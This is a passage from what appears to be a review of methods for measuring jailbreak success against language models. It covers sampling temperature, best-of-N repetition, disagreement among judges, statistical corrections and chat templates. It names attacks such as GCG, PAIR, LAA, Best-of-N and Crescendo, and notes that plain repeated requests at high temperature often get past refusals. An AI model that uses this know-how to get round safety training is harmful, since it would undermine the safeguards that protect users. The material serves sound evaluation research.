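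An experimenter who counts the best of many answers to one fixed prompt needs a temperature above 0, because the model should return the same answer each time at temperature 0. Best-of-N can work even at temperature 0 because it changes the prompt on every try.

Published results that differ in temperature therefore often differ in the number of attempts too. *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of answers per request behind published success rates ranges from one for GCG to 90 for PAIR and 10,000 for both Best-of-N and LAA. LAA's published rate was thus measured at a temperature of 1 with thousands of chances to succeed.

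### Generation Exploitation with equal numbers of answers

The comparison of Generation Exploitation (0.89, best of 392 answers) with GCG (0.31, one answer) couldn't show whether varying the decoding settings made the model more vulnerable or only supplied more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues separated the two effects by rerunning the experiment on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models with the same 100 requests. They sampled 49 answers per request under each of the original 49 decoding settings. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, above the original maximum of 1.0.

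On the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate increased as the temperature rose and as top-k and top-p allowed more tokens. These results partly contradict the original paper, which reported that some decoding settings raise the one-shot rate.

The two rates can move so differently because a higher temperature changes how success is spread across requests. For example, if two of ten requests always succeed at a low temperature and the other eight never do, the one-shot and best-of-49 rates are both 20%. If, at a higher temperature, the two easy requests succeed 80% of the time and the other eight succeed 5% of the time, the one-shot rate is still 20%. But each of the eight hard requests now has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries, which raises the best-of-49 rate to about 94%.

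Chouldechova and colleagues observed this pattern when they estimated a separate success probability for each request. As the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed, but fewer had a success probability of effectively zero. They conclude that the ASR rose because the experimenters combined decoding settings that produce varied answers with a rule that counts a request as successful if any one of many attempts succeeds, and that the settings alone did not raise it.

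The best-of-K result also held on 160 requests from another study. The flat one-shot rate is less general, because it rose more clearly with temperature on the smaller Llama 2 model.

### Asking again without a jailbreak

If repeated sampling accounts for much of an attack's success, the attack should be compared with a baseline that gets the same number of attempts. For such a baseline, Chouldechova and colleagues sent those 160 requests, unmodified, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 50 times each at temperature 2.0. The best-of-50 success rate was 0.83. In the study that supplied the requests, the same model's success rate was 0.31 with one attempt and no jailbreak. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study, LAA, reached 0.88 with about 50 attempts per request, and most of the others scored below 0.6 on this model.

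The 0.83 and the 0.88 aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different judges. The baseline may also be too high, because some of the 160 requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. The judge was the classifier released with Generation Exploitation, and it may be less accurate on the loose text that a model writes at temperature 2.0. Still, Chouldechova and colleagues' recommendation doesn't depend on the exact figure. They ask anyone who reports a best-of-K rate for a new attack to show that the attack clearly beats K unmodified requests.

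Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test under more ordinary conditions. They sent 50 unmodified AdvBench requests to the same Llama 2 model 100 times each, at temperature 0.8 with a top-k of 40 and a top-p of 0.9. The best-of-100 rate depended heavily on the judge:

| How the researchers judged success | Best-of-100 rate |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| Classifier released with Generation Exploitation | 80% |
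| Qwen3 model grading for useful content | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

With one answer per request, the same model had scored 0% under all three automated judges. That is consistent with a best-of-100 rate of 50%. If every answer had a 0.7% chance of success, about half the requests would succeed within 100 tries, but a test with one answer to each of 50 requests would find no successes about 70% of the time. Park and colleagues also found a 0% ASR for this model, using greedy decoding and the same published selection of 50 plain requests. A reader of either one-shot result could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model never answers these requests.

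Because a judge's errors also accumulate over repeated attempts, a false positive rate of 0.7% could produce the same 50% even if the model never helped. The manual review is the main evidence that this didn't happen here. The reviewer broadly agreed with the Qwen3 judge on the answers it had passed, but had no written criteria and relied on personal judgment. The review also makes the 0.83 baseline look less reliable, because the classifier used for that baseline gave 80% here, while the reviewer counted about 42%.

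Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training makes harmful answers unlikely but not impossible. They leave open another explanation, that more sampling produces more incoherent answers and some of these get past the judge, and they found such answers among the examples they read. Their top-p setting counts somewhat against that explanation because it removed the least probable tokens at every step, so the successes didn't depend on extremely unlikely tokens.

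### Does a paper need to report the target's temperature?

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue in *The Great Pretender* that temperature doesn't change the result. They tested four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, which builds up to the request over several turns) against five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When they evaluated finished attack prompts with the target at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, the attack success rate (ASR) changed by at most 18 points. The change had no consistent direction, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. Varying the target's temperature during the search also moved the ASR by at most 18 points, and only the largest model showed a mild, steady rise.

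Park and colleagues found that LAA's ASR on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. They infer that the attack relies partly on randomness in the target's answers. This change is also 18 points, so the two studies differ less in the size of the effect than in the importance they give it. Eighteen points may not alter a ranking of attacks that succeed most of the time, but here it is a tenfold increase. Testing only at temperature 0 would have made Llama 2 look almost immune to LAA.

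The choice of attack probably explains part of the disagreement. Both studies tested PAIR, and neither found a clear temperature trend for it. PAIR's success rate reached 96% in tests by Monteuuis and colleagues, who describe their target models as having fairly limited safety training. An attack that already succeeds on most requests can gain little from randomness, while LAA's 2% rate could rise a lot but hardly fall. The target model matters too, since Llama 2 7B is also the model whose one-shot rate rose with temperature in Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments, where no attack changed the prompts.

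Monteuuis and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if all k evaluations came out harmful. This rule limits what their result can support, though it doesn't explain the gap between the two results. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, the ASR was the same for ten evaluations as for one. Ten separate answers from a target at temperature 0.5 would probably have included some refusals, so the judge appears to have graded a single answer ten times. If so, they measured how temperature affects the one-shot rate, which can stay flat while the best-of-K rate climbs, as the Generation Exploitation rerun showed.

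The Best-of-N searches allowed up to 10,000 attempts, but each attempt also changed the prompt at random. With that many different prompts, a search can find one that works even if the target model's responses aren't random, so it is a poor test of whether the target's temperature matters.

Sample size weakens the case for leaving temperature out. Monteuuis and colleagues mention ten requests in their results but 1,000 in their appendix. Ten is more plausible because they drew the requests from JailbreakBench, which has only 100. Ten requests with five random seeds each give 50 runs. Even if those runs were independent, a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Such a test could easily miss a moderate effect of temperature or a consistent direction in that effect.

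Park and colleagues also used a small sample of 50 requests, so their 2% and 20% success rates represent one success and ten. If temperature made no difference, the chance of a gap at least that large would be about 0.8% by Fisher's exact test. This is reasonable evidence that temperature matters for this attack on this model, although Park and colleagues singled out the result from a larger set of comparisons.

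A third study, *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026), compared temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 and also found that the ASR rose with temperature for most models, though by very different amounts. The harmful answers also tended to become more specific at higher temperatures, which the ASR does not measure.

At most, these results suggest that temperature rarely changes the one-shot ranking of the four attacks that Monteuuis and colleagues tested, so they don't support leaving it unreported. Their paper is inconsistent on this point. In the methods section, they complain that most papers neither fix nor report the target's temperature, which makes the results incomparable, and in the closing checklist they call reporting it good practice.

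### Estimating risk over all possible answers

A one-shot rate and a best-of-100 rate both summarize the same distribution of answers a model could give. In the tail-aware study, Beyer and colleagues propose measuring more of that distribution. They score each answer's harm from 0 to 1 and define a prompt's risk as the expected highest score among n answers.

The highest score across repeated answers can differ sharply from the average score. For example, a model that always gives a vague answer scoring 0.3 has the same average as one that refuses 70% of the time, scoring 0, and gives a fully harmful answer the other 30%, scoring 1. After ten answers, the expected highest score is 0.3 for the first model and 0.97 for the second. In their experiments, the scores formed separate clusters for refusals, compliant but useless answers, and harmful answers. The attacks mainly reduced refusals and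 did little to make the compliant answers more harmful.

They ran four attacks on four models with 100 HarmBench requests, sampled many answers to each attacked prompt, and counted scores above 0.5 as successes. The results for GCG were:

| Target model | One-shot rate | Best-of-50 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers, a defense built into the weights | 3% | 11% |
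| Llama 2 7B trained to return to refusing after a compliant opening | 6% | 37% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when researchers sample one answer, but less safe when they sample 50. The two defended models look almost equally robust with one answer, but with 50, GCG broke more than three times as many requests on the Llama 2 model as on the other.

The counting rule can also change which version of an attack looks better. The researchers compared standard GCG with a version designed to make the target's first token as unpredictable as possible. On Llama 3.1 8B, standard GCG had the higher one-shot rate, 37% to 29%, but the new version had the higher best-of-50 rate, 84% to 79%. This reversal is suggestive at best, because the paper's main table lists 65% rather than 79% for standard GCG on the same model, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

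Sampling also takes much less computation than searching. On Llama 3.1 8B, one GCG step takes roughly 90 times as much computation as generating one 256-token answer. By stopping the search earlier and sampling more answers, the researchers matched the results of ordinary GCG with about 137 times less computation. A GCG test that ends with one greedy answer therefore underestimates what an attacker could achieve with the same amount of computation.

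#### Predicting rates for more attempts

Testing every request thousands of times is expensive, so some researchers fit a statistical model to a smaller test and extrapolate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) starts from the assumption that each request has its own success probability, θ, and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β. The expected best-of-K rate is then

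1 − B(α, β + K) / B(α, β)

where B is the Beta function, a standard mathematical function. The spread of θ matters as much as its average. The table compares two sets of requests that both have a one-shot rate of 1%. In one, every request has the same probability. In the other, the probabilities follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, so most requests are very hard and a few are fairly easy.

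| Attempts per request | Equal probabilities | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 37% |

An experimenter can't distinguish these cases from a one-shot rate. Estimating α and β requires sampling each request several times and keeping the results for each request separate.

Even then, a Beta distribution may not fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) sampled each request 100 times and found that some requests succeeded nearly every time, others rarely and many never. A single Beta distribution couldn't describe this pattern, so the researchers added a component for requests whose success probability is exactly zero.

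That addition has a large effect on predictions. A request with a true success probability of 0.1% has a 90% chance of producing no successes in 100 draws, so that many draws usually can't distinguish it from an impossible one. With 1,000 draws, it would succeed at least once 63% of the time. If 40% of the requests have no successes in the first 100 draws, treating them as impossible caps the predicted rate at 60%, while giving each a probability of 0.1% adds about 25 points at 1,000 draws.

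The judge's mistakes create the opposite problem, because with enough attempts they can make an impossible request appear to succeed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) includes a false positive rate for each answer in its model, along with temperature and the spread of difficulty across requests. It also counts changed versions of a prompt separately from repeated answers to each version. This matters because 100 answers to one version and one answer to each of 100 versions use the same number of attempts but test different kinds of variation.

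### Greedy decoding as a test condition

The best argument for greedy decoding is experimental control. Park and colleagues wanted to know how a change in the system prompt affects an attack, and random token choices would have added noise to that comparison. Greedy decoding also requires only one answer per request and makes the test easier for other researchers to repeat.

Greedy decoding may also give a fair estimate of the average one-shot rate. Across the four attacks and four models in the tail-aware study, Beyer and colleagues measured an ASR of 16.43% for greedy answers and 14.07% for single sampled answers. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063), but the figures are consistent with a true gap of anywhere from zero to about five points. Because both sets of answers came from the same attacked prompts, a test that compared them request by request might have detected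 a smaller difference. The average can also hide larger changes for individual attacks, as LAA's rise from 2% to 20% suggests.

The main argument against testing with greedy decoding is that deployed models typically sample their answers. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* calls the field's focus on greedy decoding a blind spot for this reason. If a model opens with a refusal 51% of the time and with compliance 49% of the time, greedy decoding would produce only the refusal. It would give the same result for a model that opens with compliance once in a million answers, although the first model poses a much greater risk to the public.

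Greedy decoding isn't always reproducible on hosted models either. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature 0. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test included no jailbreaks, and many of the differences may have been small changes in wording that wouldn't affect a judge's verdict.

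Nguyen and colleagues recommend greedy decoding as a control, but not as the only test of a model that will normally sample its answers. This makes sense because a greedy test can help isolate the effect of another setting, but estimating the risk from persistent users requires sampling many answers per request at the deployed system's temperature, top-k and top-p.

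## How much does the choice of judge change the result?

Two judges scoring the same answers can produce success rates tens of percentage points apart. Some of that gap comes from mistakes, and some from judges testing for different things. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge, so the judge's design often determines what "success" means.

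### What each kind of judge counts as success

The judge that needs the least computation is a word list, which checks only for refusal phrases. The list that Wan and colleagues tested has 37 entries, from "I'm sorry" to everyday words such as "never" and "is not". It can count jokes and mistranslations as successful jailbreaks, and it can count a complete set of harmful instructions as a refusal because the instructions include the word "never".

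More than half of the 76 papers used a trained classifier, which is a model fitted to labeled examples, but classifiers differ in their inputs and in what they check for. The HarmBench classifier takes the request and the answer and checks whether the answer is a clear instance of the requested behavior. Meta's Llama Guard 3 checks whether the text is unsafe. OpenAI's moderation service takes only the answer and has no category for misinformation.

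Almost half of the papers used a general-purpose language model as the judge, with written instructions. Some instructions are a single line asking for a harm rating from 1 to 5, while others are long lists of rules.

Human judges also need a criterion for success. For requests about weapons or hacking, Wan and colleagues' annotator counted an answer as a success if it gave any steps toward the goal, even steps that wouldn't work. For fake news, the answer had to be plausible enough to cause harm. One model answered a fake-news request with an absurd story about pirates. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's service flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody.

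StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, has a scoring method that also tests how useful an answer is. Nguyen and colleagues give the published formula as

z = (1 − r) · (s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the answer is. Suppose a model complies with a phishing request and the judge gives the email 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness. The score is (4 + 3 − 2) / 8 = 0.625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5. Two ratings of 3 would give exactly 0.5, and the answer would fail. Any refusal scores 0. The method isn't strict in every respect, because the instructions tell the judge to choose the higher rating when in doubt.

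StrongREJECT can refer to several different judges. Experimenters can give its grading instructions to any language model, or they can use the small model released with the benchmark, which was trained to produce the scores directly. Evidence that one of these judges is accurate doesn't show that the others are.

### Three judges on eight attacks

Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges: a word list, the classifier released with Generation Exploitation, and a Qwen3 model following the StrongREJECT instructions. Each rate in the table covers 150 cases, from 50 requests on each of three models.

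| Attack | Word list | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful example dialogues before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

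Translation ranks first under the word list and the classifier but last under Qwen3. Persuasive prompts rise from seventh under the word list to first under Qwen3, but that first-place ranking may be unreliable because the same Qwen3 model wrote the prompts. Qwen3 also gave Vicuna's selected answer the maximum score for all 50 requests.

DeepInception, the fixed science-fiction template, succeeded in none of the 150 cases according to the classifier and in 56 according to Qwen3. This comparison is cleaner than the one for translation, where the attack produced four answers per request and the judges may not have scored the same ones. DeepInception produced only one, so the choice of answer can't explain the gap. The classifier may fail to recognize harm inside a story, or Qwen3 may too readily count stories as successes. Only human labels for these answers could settle the question.

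The classifier passed far more translation answers than Qwen3 did but far fewer DeepInception answers, so no fixed adjustment would convert one judge's rates into another's.

### Two common judges on 5.27 million answers

Beyer and colleagues found the same problem on a much larger scale. They ran ten attacks on 25 models with 300 HarmBench requests and collected 5,269,564 answers. Both the HarmBench classifier and the small trained StrongREJECT model labeled every answer.

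StrongREJECT gave lower success rates, as its stricter definition would suggest. The gap varied across attacks and models, so the choice of judge could change their rankings. The gap reached 25 points for particular attacks and 24 points for particular models, and it differed considerably even among four models derived from Mistral 7B.

Beyer and colleagues counted a request as broken if the judge marked any answer during the attack as a success, so small disagreements about single answers could become large ones about requests. The comparison has no human labels, so there is no way to tell which judge, if either, matches human readers where the two conflict.

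### Which judges agree with people?

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two sets of human-labeled answers. Five of the judges need a language model, and Mu gave all five the same one so that differences would come from their methods. On a set of 400 answers that included refusals, JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time. StrongREJECT agreed 89.5% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did noticeably worse.

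Each set came from a team that had also built one of the six judges, so the set could favor that team's judge. But JADES came first on both sets, including the one from another team.

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with three small language models on 596 answers. Three people had labeled each answer, and Gao used the majority label. We can use the published percentages to work out how many answers each judge got wrong in Gao's study and in Mu's second set, which contains no refusals.

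| Study | Judge | Real successes found | Failures wrongly passed | ASR by judge | ASR by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu | JADES | 67 of 73 | 10 of 257 | 23.3% | 22.1% |
| Mu | StrongREJECT instructions | 65 of 73 | 15 of 257 | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| Mu | JailbreakBench | 55 of 73 | 30 of 257 | 25.8% | 22.1% |
| Gao | HarmBench classifier | 263 of 270 | 52 of 326 | 52.9% | 45.3% |
| Gao | Phi-3.5-mini | 175 of 270 | 41 of 326 | 36.2% | 45.3% |
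| Gao | Qwen2.5-7B | 47 of 270 | 3 of 326 | 8.4% | 45.3% |
| Gao | Qwen2.5-3B | 16 of 270 | 2 of 326 | 3.0% | 45.3% |

In Mu's study, the JailbreakBench judge got 48 of 330 answers wrong, but it overstated the attack success rate (ASR) by less than four percentage points because many of its false positives and false negatives canceled out. They wouldn't cancel on a safer model, which would give fewer harmful answers for the judge to miss. If only 2% of answers were truly harmful, the same error rates would give an ASR of about 13%.

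Gao advises researchers to prefer a trained classifier to a prompted language model, but the evidence for that advice covers only small models with one short, untuned prompt. In Mu's study, a 27-billion-parameter model with more structured instructions did slightly better than the HarmBench classifier.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report the least favorable results for judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They collected 6,642 human labels for answers from several attacks and models, and found that four common judges often did little better than chance. All of these answers had already passed the trained StrongREJECT judge, so the sample lacked obvious refusals, which judges usually get right, and the result doesn't describe accuracy over all answers. It is still worrying, because a reported success rate counts only answers that a judge has accepted.

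### Changing only the instructions or the threshold

The wording of the judge's instructions can change the result even when the judge model and the answers stay the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) sent 400 HarmBench requests to six models without any attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the answers under 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. The prompts differed in whether they told the judge to check an answer claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they described the judge as an expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

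DeepSeek V3's harmful-answer rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 prompts, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Most of the variation came from wording alone. Two prompts of the same design gave DeepSeek V3 rates of 13.3% and 33.3%. The models' order also changed, with GLM-5 looking less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one prompt (7.9% versus 5.8%) and safer under another (15.0% versus 16.8%), though DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every prompt.

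These swings probably overstate the problem for most jailbreak tests. The rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, but the rate for every other kind of request varied by at most 5.4 points. Some tests include no copyright requests, such as the 300-request comparison by Beyer and colleagues. Zhang had no human labels, so the study doesn't show which prompt is most accurate.

Zhang also tried three judge models and found that GLM-5 reported more harm than the others. But Zhang gave GLM-5 only the third wording of each prompt, which also produced higher rates with Claude, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the judge model from the effect of the wording.

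Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate answers to GCG attacks for harm from 1 to 5, then calculated the ASR for the same answers using two thresholds. The ASR was 4.6% when they counted ratings of 3 or more as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only a 5, as some published work does.

The threshold matters less when a judge rarely uses the middle of its scale. With another prompt, which used a scale from 0 to 10, the ASR ranged only from 5.6% to 6.2% because most scores were at the ends. For most attacks, the average score from Nguyen and colleagues' Qwen3 judge was almost equal to the success rate, which suggests that this judge also scored nearly all answers close to 0 or 1. Readers can check this when a paper publishes the distribution of scores.

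Wan and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the same GCG answers using four prompts from published papers. The ASRs ranged from 4.4% to 6.3%. The prompt that stated its criteria and asked for a yes-or-no verdict agreed best with the human labels, but the prompts differed in too many ways to tell why.

### Equally safe models with different success rates

With a true success rate of α, the expected ASR is TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α), as the first section explained. The first term is the real successes that the judge recognizes, and the second is the failures that it wrongly passes. If TPR or FPR differs between two models, their ASRs can differ even when α is the same. Wan and colleagues' data contain a real example. Their annotator found that GCG succeeded on 22 of 520 requests with Llama 2 and 26 of 520 with Llama 3, a difference that chance could easily explain. Two of the automated judges ranked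 the models in opposite orders:

| Judge | Target model | Real successes found | Failures wrongly passed | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Llama 2 7B | 17 of 22 | 6 of 498 | 4.4% |
| HarmBench classifier | Llama 3 8B | 10 of 26 | 0 of 494 | 1.9% |
| OpenAI moderation | Llama 2 7B | 7 of 22 | 11 of 498 | 3.5% |
| OpenAI moderation | Llama 3 8B | 6 of 26 | 34 of 494 | 7.7% |

On Llama 2, the HarmBench classifier has a TPR of 77.3% and an FPR of 1.2%, and α is 4.23%. The formula gives a measured success rate of 4.42%, of which 3.27 percentage points come from real successes and 1.15 from mistakes. On Llama 3, the classifier detected only 38% of the successes, mainly because it rejected answers to misinformation requests. OpenAI's service made Llama 3 look worse by flagging its refusals, many of which mentioned bombs or weapons.

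The gap between the models was statistically significant when measured with OpenAI's service, but not with the HarmBench classifier, after a correction for multiple comparisons. One person produced the human labels, so another annotator's counts might have differed somewhat.

Beyer and colleagues describe a similar case involving better-known models. In a 2024 paper, OpenAI researchers compared their o1 model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. An automated judge rated about 87.5% of o1's answers and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers rated 92% and 90% as safe, which is close enough that chance could easily explain the difference (p ≈ 0.38). The automated figures are approximate because Beyer and colleagues estimated them from a chart. They also note that larger internal tests supported the OpenAI paper's broader conclusions.

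### Correcting for known errors

If experimenters know a judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives this correction, which statisticians developed in 1978:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the first section's example, two models that each complied half the time had measured ASRs of 60% and 46%. For the first model, the judge's TPR was 90% and its FPR was 30%, so the correction gives (60 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 50%. For the second, the TPR was 76% and the FPR was 16%, so it gives (46 − 16) / (76 − 16) = 50%.

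Experimenters have to estimate TPR and FPR from answers that people have labeled. The correction also assumes that TPR is higher than FPR (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). When the two are close, the correction magnifies small errors (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). For the HarmBench classifier in Gao's study, an error of one point in the ASR would change the corrected rate by about 1.2 points. For Qwen2.5-3B, which found only 16 of 270 successes, the change would be about 19 points.

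Using one set of error rates for several models is also risky. In the Llama example, the HarmBench classifier had a combined TPR of 56.3% and a combined FPR of 0.6% across both models. Correcting with these rates would give 6.9% for Llama 2 and 2.4% for Llama 3, widening the false gap from 2.5 points to 4.5, even though the rates were measured on the same answers.

One way to avoid this problem is to have people label a random sample of each model's answers. Suppose they find 10% of the sample harmful, while the judge marks 15% of the sample and 18% of all the answers as harmful. The judge's labels suggest that the full set is slightly more harmful than the sample, so the estimate would rise from 10% to as much as 13%, depending on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones.

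Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction. They multiply the ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that people also consider harmful. This removes false positives but doesn't add back successes the judge missed, as Gao acknowledges. For the HarmBench classifier, it lowers the ASR from 52.9% to 44.1%, close to the human figure of 45.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers the ASR from 8.4% to 7.9%, slightly further from the human figure.

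Precision also depends on how often the attack works. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 83.5% in Gao's data, where almost half the answers were harmful. If only 5% were harmful, the same true and false positive rates would give a precision of about 24%. Experimenters therefore can't apply a precision figure from one study to a much safer model.

### False positives over many answers

In a best-of-K test, a request counts as broken if the judge marks any of its K answers as a success, so the chance of a false success grows with K. If every answer actually fails and the judge's mistakes are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − FPR)^K, where FPR is the judge's false positive rate. The table gives this chance for the false positive rates on Mu's set without refusals.

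| Judge | 1 answer | 10 answers | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 3.9% | 33% | 86% |
| StrongREJECT instructions | 5.8% | 45% | 95% |
| JailbreakBench | 11.7% | 71% | 99.8% |

Most models refuse often, which makes the problem smaller. If a model refuses 90% of the time and JADES never scores a refusal as a success, it would wrongly count 18% of requests as broken after 50 answers, instead of 86%. That would still be a serious error in a test of a well-protected model.

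Schwinn and colleagues found that false positives especially benefit Best-of-N, which can try thousands of prompts per request. They also found that evaluations become more reliable when experimenters collect several accepted answers for each request. In the earlier example of a judge with a 1% false positive rate and 50 failed answers, requiring two accepted answers would cut the chance of a false success from 39.5% to 9%. The stricter rule would also miss some requests on which the attack truly succeeded only once.

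### Judge temperature and repeated verdicts

A judge that samples its words can label the same answer harmful once and safe the next time. To measure how much this matters, Monteuuis and colleagues used the 1- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 as judges in the tests described in the previous section. They set the temperature to 0, 0.5 or 1 and varied how many harmful verdicts in a row counted as a success, up to ten.

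With the judge at temperature 0.5, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge tested. PAIR's ASR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared at temperature 0, so it came from the judge's randomness.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict inflates the ASR. But the ten-verdict rule can reject many real successes, because a judge that recognizes a harmful answer 95% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. A majority vote over ten verdicts would reduce the randomness while rejecting fewer real successes.

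According to the paper's introduction, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the single-verdict ASR by up to 54 points, but according to its results section, the same change lowers the ASR by 15 to 54 points. The 54-point figure is Crescendo's fall from 86% to 32%, and it applies to ten verdicts rather than one.

The data support the claim that a higher judge temperature lowers the ten-verdict rate, the share of answers called harmful ten times in a row. Suppose a judge at temperature 1 would call an answer harmful 60% of the time. At temperature 0, the judge always picks the more likely label, so it would call that answer harmful all ten times. At temperature 1, it would do so only 0.6% of the time. An answer with a 40% chance of being called harmful at temperature 1 would never be called harmful at temperature 0, and would almost never be called harmful ten times in a row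 at temperature 1. With a single verdict, a higher temperature could raise or lower the rate, because the first answer would be called harmful less often and the second more often.

For Crescendo, even the single-verdict rate probably fell, assuming that the judge graded the same answers at both temperatures. If the answers that passed at temperature 0 all had the same chance of passing at temperature 1, that chance was about 91%, since 86% × 0.906^10 is about 32%. One verdict would then give an ASR of about 78%, or less if the chances were unequal. Answers that failed at temperature 0 could add at most 7 points, which would still leave the rate below 86%.

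When the search for attack prompts accepted a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row from the judge, the final ten-verdict ASR was 12 to 30 points higher than when one harmful verdict was enough. The judge's temperature during the search made little difference, except for Best-of-N with the larger judge, where it changed the ASR by up to 30 points.

All of these figures probably come from the same small test of ten requests and 50 runs. A drop of 12 to 24 points would then be six to twelve runs, which could come from two or three requests. Crescendo's fall from 86% to 32% is harder to dismiss, because it would be a drop from 43 runs to 16, and a loss of 27 runs must involve at least six of the ten requests. For Best-of-N with the larger judge, the ten-verdict ASR differed by up to 50 points between seeds.

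The study is good evidence that papers should report the judge's temperature and the number of verdicts, but it only weakly indicates how large the effect would be for other attacks and judges. Setting the temperature to 0 makes verdicts easier to repeat, but they can still be consistently wrong.

### Are automated judges good enough?

Beyer and colleagues also present the case for accepting imperfect judges. Language is ambiguous, so no set of rules will cover every answer, and automated judges are the only practical way to label answers at scale. Reading their 5.27 million answers at one per minute would take one person about 44 years of full-time work. They add that researchers keep developing judges that use more precise definitions and come closer to human judgment.

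Mu's results support the claim that judges have improved, since JADES, from 2025, did much better than JailbreakBench's 2024 judge. Large differences between attacks can also show up even with a poor judge. Wan and colleagues compared GCG with an attack that edits a model's internal computations so that it stops refusing. The editing attack scored 58 to 91 points higher than GCG under all eight automated judges.

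There is a good argument for using automated judges, but they still need checking. Schwinn and colleagues' results suggest that a judge with high average accuracy can fail on answers from a new attack, and some judges make more false positives on defended models. Beyer and colleagues recommend that people check about 100 answers for each new attack or defense, which takes little work compared with running the experiment.

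When people check a judge's decisions, they should include answers it rejected, because accepted answers can reveal only false positives. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of a model's answers, and people read 50 accepted and 50 rejected ones. If 40 of the accepted answers and one of the rejected answers are harmful, the estimated true rate is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 2% = 9.8%. One more harmful answer among the rejected ones would raise the estimate to 11.6%, so a check of this size can reveal a badly wrong judge but can't reliably detect a difference of two percentage points between models.

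## What do system prompts, chat templates and other model settings change?

Changing the chat template or system prompt can raise or lower the attack success rate (ASR) by tens of percentage points, even if the attack stays the same.

### How software assembles the text

A model reads one continuous string of tokens, so the chat template uses markers to separate the parts of a conversation. A typical template puts the system prompt first and the user's message second, each between an opening and a closing marker, and ends with a marker that shows where the model's answer begins. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) describes this assembly as deterministic and points out that the model responds to the whole text, not just the user's message.

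Experimenters often write only the user's message and leave the rest of the prompt to a software library. If the library's template includes a default system prompt, the model receives a system prompt the experimenter didn't write. Attack code that builds the text itself may leave that prompt out. Templates for the same model can also differ by organization. For Llama 3.1, Meta recommends one template, while Hugging Face's popular library for running open models uses another by default. These differences don't produce error messages, and Beyer and colleagues write that finding them usually takes tedious checks for each model and implementation.

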